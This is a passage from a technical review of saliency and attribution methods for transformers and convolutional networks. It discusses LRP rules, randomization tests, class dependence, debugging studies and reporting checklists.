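Discarding the negative products still loses information because, as with the z+ rule, the size of the evidence against the class has no effect on the map. If the software discards negative products before averaging over heads, opposite contributions from two heads also don't cancel, so 1 and −1 average to 0.5 instead of 0.

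Other methods avoid multiplying the layers together. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (Liao, Gao and Zhang, 2025) multiplies the classification token's attention weights by the values, entry by entry, weights each channel by the gradient of the logit, and adds up the maps of all layers. It sets negative channel gradients to zero to exclude negative effects on the class score. This step is safer in convolutional networks, where activations after a ReLU are never negative. Values in a transformer can be negative, so the step can also remove positive contributions, such as the +6 from a gradient of −2 times a value of −3.

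Jeanneret and colleagues change the network instead. In their Hindered Transformer, the patches never exchange information with each other, and the classification token only collects contributions from them. The logit is therefore an exact sum over patches, and applying the class's weights to each patch's contribution gives the saliency map. Because the last layer acts directly on the map, no chain of matrices can remove its influence. This design somewhat reduces accuracy.

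### Relevance rules for attention and normalization

In ReLU networks, basic LRP equals gradient ⊙ input, and the scores plus the biases' contributions add up to the logit. In transformers, two operations prevent gradient ⊙ input scores from adding up this way.

The first is multiplication. If y = a · b with a = 2 and b = 3, gradient ⊙ input gives each factor a score of 6, so the total is 12 although y is 6. The same doubling occurs whenever an attention layer multiplies an attention weight by a value.

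The second is layer normalization. Doubling a token's vector leaves the normalized vector unchanged, if we ignore the small constant that prevents division by zero. The logit's slope in the direction of the token's vector is therefore zero, so the gradient ⊙ input scores of the vector's entries add up to zero, whatever the value of the logit.

Ali and colleagues (2022) solve both problems by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation in layer normalization as constants in the backward pass. Fixing the attention weights sends all the relevance to the values, and fixing the standard deviation makes layer normalization linear. For the vector (3, 1), with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, the first normalized entry is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. The inputs receive relevances of 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to 1 as they should.

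With fixed attention weights, no relevance reaches the queries and keys, which determine where the network attends. AttnLRP, introduced in 2024, gives half the relevance of a product to each factor and passes the attention weights' half back through the softmax. If x_i are the scores, s_i the resulting weights and R_i their relevance, score i receives

x_i (R_i − s_i Σ_j R_j)

This way of passing relevance back through the softmax does not conserve it. For scores of 2 and 0, the softmax weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the scores receive 0.24 and 0. The remaining 0.76 is attributed to a kind of hidden bias, since softmax returns positive weights even when all scores are zero.

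| Operation | Gradient ⊙ input | Ali and colleagues | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight times value | Doubles the total | Conserves it, all to the value | Conserves it, half to each factor |
| Softmax | Does not conserve it | Receives none | Does not conserve it |
| Layer normalization | Scores add up to zero | Conserves it | Conserves it |

Conservation alone does not keep the later layers in the map, since the z+ rule conserves relevance too. The signs of the trained matrices matter more. Consider a network with one head per layer and no skip connections or MLPs, and hold its attention weights fixed. The score of input token j for class k at output token i is then

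(A_L … A_1)_ij × (x_j · W v_k)

where W is the product of the trained matrices that carry the values, and v_k contains the class's weights. The first factor is the rollout of a network without skip connections, and it can converge to rank 1. The second factor still depends on the class and can be negative. If two tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), both attention weights are 0.5 and W is the identity, a class with weights (1, −1) gets the map (0.5, −0.5), and a class with weights (−1, 1) gets (−0.5, 0.5).

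The measured convergence of rollout therefore does not imply that these LRP maps ignore the class. However, applying the z+ rule to the trained matrices would remove the negative entries from W, and the chain could then collapse as it does in convolutional networks. This is an inference, because Sixt and colleagues traced signals back only through convolutional networks.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares AttnLRP with gradient methods on language models. It attributes outputs to the models' attention heads and MLPs instead of input tokens, and scores each method by how well the components it ranks highest preserve the model's performance. On four arithmetic tasks, AttnLRP scored between 0.72 and 1.19, while gradient ⊙ input scored 0.14 on each. Integrated gradients beat AttnLRP on all ten tasks, though often by only 0.01 or 0.02. On four grammar tasks, all three methods scored nearly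 the same. The results suggest that gradient ⊙ input can fail badly in transformers, but they don't establish that the missing conservation is the cause. The experiments also don't test whether a token map depends on the class.

### Randomizing the weights of vision transformers

*qZACH-ViT* tests six attribution methods on a small medical image classifier by randomizing all its weights. One method is an intrinsic map, which the network calculates as part of its prediction. Another, RISE, hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes. The table compares the maps before and after randomization, averaged over 28 images.

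| Method | Cosine | Rank correlation | Overlap of top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| GradCAM on tokens | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Intrinsic map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |

By rank correlation, all six methods depend at least partly on the weights, though the last two seem to ignore them completely when measured by cosine. Gradient-weighted rollout probably has a cosine of 1.000 because both of its maps are nearly flat. This network has no classification token, so the method averages over all patches. If the gradients are small, the method's matrix is close to the identity, which gives every patch nearly the same average score. Even two unrelated maps have a cosine of 0.9999 if their scores vary by 1% around the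 same mean.

The order of the patches in such a flat map can still be informative. Gradient-weighted rollout had a higher rank correlation than plain rollout with the effect of covering single patches (0.196 against 0.047), and it did better when patches were removed in order of their scores. The study reports these results cautiously because of the high cosine, but both tests use only the order of the patches, which did change with the weights.

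The network has only two transformer blocks, so its rollout provides little evidence about convergence in deep networks. Replacing all the weights at once also cannot show whether a map depends on the last layers.

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested larger networks on photographs of pets. They replaced the weights of ten randomly chosen layers and calculated 1 minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps, so higher values mean a larger change. GradientSHAP averages gradients over several baselines and noisy copies of the image.

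| Network | Gradient | Integrated gradients | GradientSHAP | GradCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, pre-trained | 0.832 | 0.800 | 0.930 | 0.693 |
| ViT-L/16, pre-trained | 0.785 | 0.801 | 0.922 | 0.571 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.788 | 0.688 | 0.773 | 0.619 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.890 | 0.803 | 0.888 | 0.575 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.848 | 0.713 | 0.801 | 0.593 |
| ResNet-50, pre-trained | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.904 |

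The maps of both transformers clearly depend on the weights. For three of the four methods in the table, the maps changed less in the larger transformer (303 million parameters) than in the smaller one (86 million). This may be partly because ten layers are a smaller share of a larger network, but that cannot fully explain the effect of size, because the maps of ResNet-101 changed more than those of ResNet-18 for every method except GradCAM.

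Pre-training had a larger effect than size in this comparison. It raised the gradient's value for ResNet-50 from 0.848 to 0.998, so comparing the pre-trained transformers with convolutional networks trained from scratch is misleading. Cedro and Chlebus chose the layers at random, so their results don't separate the effects of early and late layers. They did not test rollout or LRP, the methods whose behavior the theory predicts most clearly.

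### Tests on language models

Tests of token maps for language models often change the text instead of the weights. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares several methods, including gradient ⊙ input, LIME and occlusion, on six language models and seven prompts. Its deletion test removes tokens in order of their scores. Its sufficiency test measures how much of the evidence for a fixed response remains when the model is given only the highest-scoring tokens.

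These tests can show that a map finds words the model relies on, but they share a limitation with occlusion tests on photographs. In a question about Paris, the word "Paris" may matter for almost any answer, so a map that highlights it can score well even if the map doesn't depend on the answer. The random logit test would check for that dependence directly. A language model has a logit for every token in its vocabulary, so a user can compare the map for the word the model produced with the map for a plausible alternative.

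## When can a map be trusted as an account of the network's decision?

A map that stays the same for two different answers is a serious problem for some users and harmless for others, depending on what they want from the map. The table lists four common purposes.

| Purpose | The user's question | Does the map need information from the later layers? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding regions | Where are the features that the network detects? | Often not, if the input contains evidence for only one class |
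| Telling classes apart | Why "cat" and not "dog"? | Yes |
| Debugging | What is wrong with the network or its training data? | Yes, if the fault is in the later layers or the user wants to know whether a suspicious feature affects the output |
| Justifying a decision | Why did this input get this output? | Yes, and even that is rarely enough |

Finding regions is the least demanding use of a saliency map. Sixt and colleagues mention a project that used saliency maps to improve the classification of whale sounds. Such a project can succeed even if the maps don't explain any single classification, because the researchers can measure whether the classifier improves.

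### One disease in a scan, two animals in a photograph

*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Böhle, Eitel and colleagues, 2019) applied LRP to a convolutional network that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain MRI scans. The resulting maps score each voxel, or three-dimensional pixel. According to Sixt and colleagues, the study used the z+ rule (α = 1, β = 0), so its maps probably contain little information from the later layers. But Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that this may not matter much here, because local, low-level features are enough to predict the disease, and the scans contain no conflicting evidence since the disease affects the whole brain.

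Suppose the early layers detect damage in two regions, with strengths 3 and 1, and the later layers add the two values. The regions then contribute 3 and 1 to the output, and a map that shows only what the early layers detected is right. Now suppose the later layers multiply the first value by 0.1 before adding. The contributions become 0.3 and 1, so the second region matters more, but the pattern of a fully converged z+ map doesn't change. The defence of the brain maps therefore depends on the later layers giving all signs of the disease similar weights in the same direction. This is plausible for a disease that affects the whole brain, but the map can't confirm it.

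The review *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* describes three studies of Alzheimer's networks whose maps consistently highlighted the hippocampi and other parts of the temporal lobe. Doctors already associate these regions with the disease, so the agreement supports using the maps to find relevant regions. It is weaker evidence of how the networks reach their decisions, because a map of the tissue that early layers respond to could highlight the same regions.

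Comparing patients' maps with those of healthy people requires more care because the scores in an LRP map add up to the class score, as *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection* notes. Suppose the score for "Alzheimer's" is 5 for a patient and 1 for a healthy person, and a converged map assigns 10% of the relevance to the hippocampi in both cases. The hippocampi then receive 0.5 in the patient's map and 0.1 in the healthy person's. A researcher could take this for a fivefold increase in the importance of the hippocampi, although every other region increases by the same factor. The gain in relevance compared with healthy controls, one of the statistics in the review, can mislead in this way unless researchers first divide each map by its total.

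Readers also need to know which LRP rule and parameters a medical study used. *Patch individual filter layers in CNNs to harness the spatial homogeneity*, another neuroimaging study, set β to 4 (and therefore α to 5) because this worked well in practice. Signals can converge less strongly with this setting than under the z+ rule.

A photograph of a cat and a dog lacks the features that make the brain scans a favourable case. The early layers detect the ears and fur of both animals, and only the later layers determine that the dog's ears count against "cat". A map without information from the later layers can't show which animal supports which answer, and the z+ maps for the two animals in such a photograph were almost identical. For the same reason, the argument that Sixt and colleagues make for the Alzheimer's maps would not cover a network that has to choose between two forms of dementia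 that damage some of the same regions.

### Why benchmarks missed the problem

Researchers usually tested saliency maps on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, where each image has a single class of object. On such images, a map that does not depend on the class can still get a perfect score. But if a photograph shows a cat and a dog, a map that highlights both equally puts only half the relevance on the right animal, whichever class is being explained.

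Researchers also had no ground truth to check maps against, so they could blame an odd map on the network instead of the method. A map that looks right can still be wrong. Sixt and colleagues cite a finding by Geirhos and colleagues (2019) that convolutional networks respond more to texture than to shape, so they mislabel a picture with the outline of a cat and the texture of an elephant. Modified backpropagation methods tend to highlight outlines, so their map of such a picture would show the cat's outline, although the texture determined the answer.

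ROAR (remove and retrain) takes much more computation, but it did not expose the problem either. It deletes the pixels that a map scores highest and trains a new network on the altered images. If the new network is much less accurate, the deleted pixels contained information that the task requires. Integrated gradients depends on the last layer and guided backpropagation barely does, yet they did equally badly in this test, and both did worse than random scores. One reason may be that ROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, not what the original network used.

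### Do maps reveal faults to the people who use them?

In a debugging study, researchers plant a fault and check whether the maps expose it. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, 2020) tested several attribution methods on faults in the training data, the model and the test images. The data faults were wrong labels and a misleading background that correlated with the label. The model fault was a network with some of its weights re-initialised.

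The maps revealed the misleading background but did not conclusively identify the wrongly labelled training images. Methods that modify backpropagation failed to detect the fault in the model because their maps did not depend on the weights of the higher layers. An engineer using such a method would see the same maps for a network with a broken classifier as for a working one.

Adebayo also asked people to identify defective models using attribution maps. The participants failed and relied mainly on the models' predictions. That strategy works only if a defective model makes visible mistakes. A model that gets the right answer from a misleading background makes none as long as the background stays the same, and a map would be most useful in that case.

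The results for the misleading background also depend on knowing what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) points out that the earlier tests assumed the user already suspected a particular cue. It compares explanations of models that rely on a planted cue with those of models that don't, and finds that explanations that reveal suspected cues seem to be less effective at revealing unexpected ones. Maps also wrongly indicated reliance on the cue in models that did not use it.

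*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation detect an unknown cue, and concludes, more optimistically, that some of them may be effective. The two conclusions are easier to reconcile if we separate the information in a map from what a person can read from it. A statistical comparison can detect small differences between the maps of many models, but an engineer normally has one model and no clean copy to compare it with.

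*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* cites a 2020 user study in which LRP maps improved participants' understanding of an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images.

Maps that lack information from the later layers can still lead researchers to a real fault. In *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, Tinauer, Heber and colleagues (2022) studied networks that distinguish patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, using scans of 128 patients and 290 controls. Maps from deep Taylor decomposition highlighted features outside the brain, which a diagnosis shouldn't depend on. The paper calls these features crucial for the classifier's decision. A deep Taylor map alone can't establish this, because the early layers may detect features that the later layers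 don't use. But the map is a good reason to cover the area outside the brain and check whether the output changes.

### A planted cue in a driving system

*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) did more to establish what its networks relied on. It examined whether a driving system uses the same evidence in a real scene and in a simulated copy of it. To make each map, the software searches for a small change to the image that moves the network's output by a set amount, then scores each pixel by the size of its change. This search uses the whole network, so the maps reflect the later layers, and it doesn't rely on a modified backward pass.

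To test the method, they fine-tuned two copies of a network that predicts the steering angle from an image:

- One copy learned to read a small patch in the corner of the image, whose brightness encoded the correct angle. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the patch and hardly changed when the road changed.
- The other copy saw the same kind of patch during training, but with meaningless brightness, so it had to keep using the road.

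They then took 60 new images and set the patch to encode the original network's prediction. Both copies now agreed with the original network equally well (0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so one could not tell from the outputs that one copy was ignoring the road, but one could tell from the maps. In the copy that relied on the patch, the patch received 3.5 times the share of the scores expected from its area, compared with 0.7 times in the copy that used the road and 0.9 times in the original network.

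This is good evidence that the maps can reveal a fault that the outputs hide. But the patch covered 4.9% of the image, so 3.5 times its expected share is only about 17% of the total score. The other 83% fell on parts of the image that hardly affected the prediction. An engineer would notice the patch by comparing the copies, but would be mostly wrong to read a single map as a list of reasons. Safaei and colleagues also knew where the patch was, and they could not build a similar test for their two other networks, which mark lane lines and the drivable area.

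*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends a similar procedure for text. Researchers add known shortcut words to the training data, verify that the trained model uses them, and only then check whether the maps rank those words highly. Without the verification, a map that misses the shortcut words could be right, because the model might not use them.

### What a weight-sensitive map leaves open

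Someone who has to justify a single decision to a patient or loan applicant, for instance, needs more than a map that depends on all the weights. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) prove that if the class of possible models is rich enough, a feature's score from a complete and linear method places no restriction on how the model behaves near the input. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output, and linear if the map of a sum of two models is the sum of their maps. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

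A model with one input is enough to show how this happens. Compare

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x − 4 ReLU(x − 1)

at x = 2. Both output 2, and both output 0 at the baseline x = 0. Integrated gradients therefore gives the input a score of 2 in both models. But a small increase in x raises f and lowers g. An applicant who asks whether a higher income would help needs to know which model the bank uses, and the score doesn't tell them. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that a test based only on such scores can do no better than random guessing at this question.

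Some maps are useful despite the theorem. The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The gradient distinguishes the two models (its value is 1 for f and −1 for g), but it measures sensitivity, not contribution. The theorem also shows that a map can't be trusted just because it depends on the weights, since integrated gradients uses every layer and still can't answer the applicant's question.

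A single score per input also can't show how inputs work together. Suppose one model outputs 1 only if two conditions both hold, and another outputs 1 if at least one holds. When both conditions hold, both models output 1, and Shapley values with a zero baseline give each condition a score of 1/2 in either model. But removing one condition changes the first model's output and not the second's.

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, tested this kind of problem with artificial datasets built from logical rules, so they could work out every valid way to reach the right class. Every saliency method they analysed missed some necessary information in at least some scenarios, and many gave non-zero scores to inputs that did not affect the class. Scores for pairs of inputs were better at distinguishing logical relations. In the example above, the interaction between the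 two conditions is +1 if the model requires both and −1 if either is enough.

Whoever presents an explanation also has a lot of freedom in choosing the method. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of this disagreement is legitimate because the methods measure different things, and separately trained networks can also differ on the same image. But someone defending a decision could pick the map that looks most reasonable. It is safer to change the highlighted part of the input, run the network again and report what happens to the output.

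### How recent studies use the randomization test

In *LAYER*, Zeng, Perti and colleagues (2025) trained a network to detect myofascial pain, a common cause of chronic back pain, in three-dimensional ultrasound scans of 113 people. Their software divides each scan into six layers of tissue, such as skin, fat and muscle, and blanks out one layer at a time. The layer's score is the absolute change this causes in the network's output before conversion to a probability.

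As a check, the paper replaced all the network's weights with random ones. The average score fell from 0.125 to 0.0000845, a factor of about 1,500, though one figure caption gives a factor of more than 2,400. The paper concludes that the scores depend on what the network learned and not on the structure of the images.

The conclusion is probably right, but the check is weak evidence for it because it compares only the size of the scores. If the logit of a randomized network were 1,000 times smaller, the average score in a z+ map would fall by the same factor, even if the map looked the same. A method that ignores the later layers could therefore pass the check. Testing whether the six layers of tissue kept their order would have been more informative.

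Each score comes from running the whole network, which is the better reason to trust that the scores take the later layers into account. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the tissues with high scores could be targets for treatment, but the scores describe what one network responds to and aren't evidence about back pain itself. Sarpong and Commey list treating importance in a model as importance in the world among the common misreadings of attribution maps.

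Safaei and colleagues compared the maps' patterns instead of their sizes. They randomized the steering network from the output layer downwards and calculated the rank correlation between each new map and the original. The correlation fell from 1.00 to a minimum of 0.44 partway through, and was 0.56 when the whole network was random. The maps of the other two networks became almost constant, which leaves the rank correlation undefined.

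These results show that the steering maps depend on the trained weights, but not how strongly, since the correlation was higher for the fully random network than for a partly random one. Safaei and colleagues attribute the remaining correlation of 0.56 to the influence of the input image. The comparison also can't detect changes of sign, because the scores are absolute values.

Passing the randomization test guarantees little, as another result from Safaei and colleagues shows. They measured how far the evidence shifts between real and simulated scenes, once with their own maps and once with plain gradient maps. The two measurements had a rank correlation of 0.874 for the drivable area but only 0.128 for steering, even though the steering maps had passed the test. The researchers conclude that a mismatch between the maps can be a reason to reject or investigate a simulated scene, but a match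 does not show that the system is safe.

### What should a study report?

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution maps. It covers the exact output that the map explains, the baseline, and any processing before display, such as taking absolute values or clipping. Under the eighth item, studies should report the result of at least one randomization test, with either random weights or random labels. If a method is largely insensitive to the weights, Sarpong and Commey advise against using it alone to support strong claims about a model's reasoning. They consider these tests necessary but not sufficient, so the ninth item adds a measure of faithfulness and a measure of stability. No professional body has adopted the checklist.

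The ten-item checklist would prevent some of the confusion in the literature, but its item on randomization is too vague. In a sample report for integrated gradients on a ResNet-50, the entry for this item records only that the method passed under cascading randomization. That result depends on whether the researchers kept the signs of the scores. A useful entry would name the similarity score, the treatment of signs and the layers with random weights, and would give the result for the last layer separately. The checklist also has no item for maps of two different classes on the same input, which researchers need if they claim to show why a network chose one answer over another.
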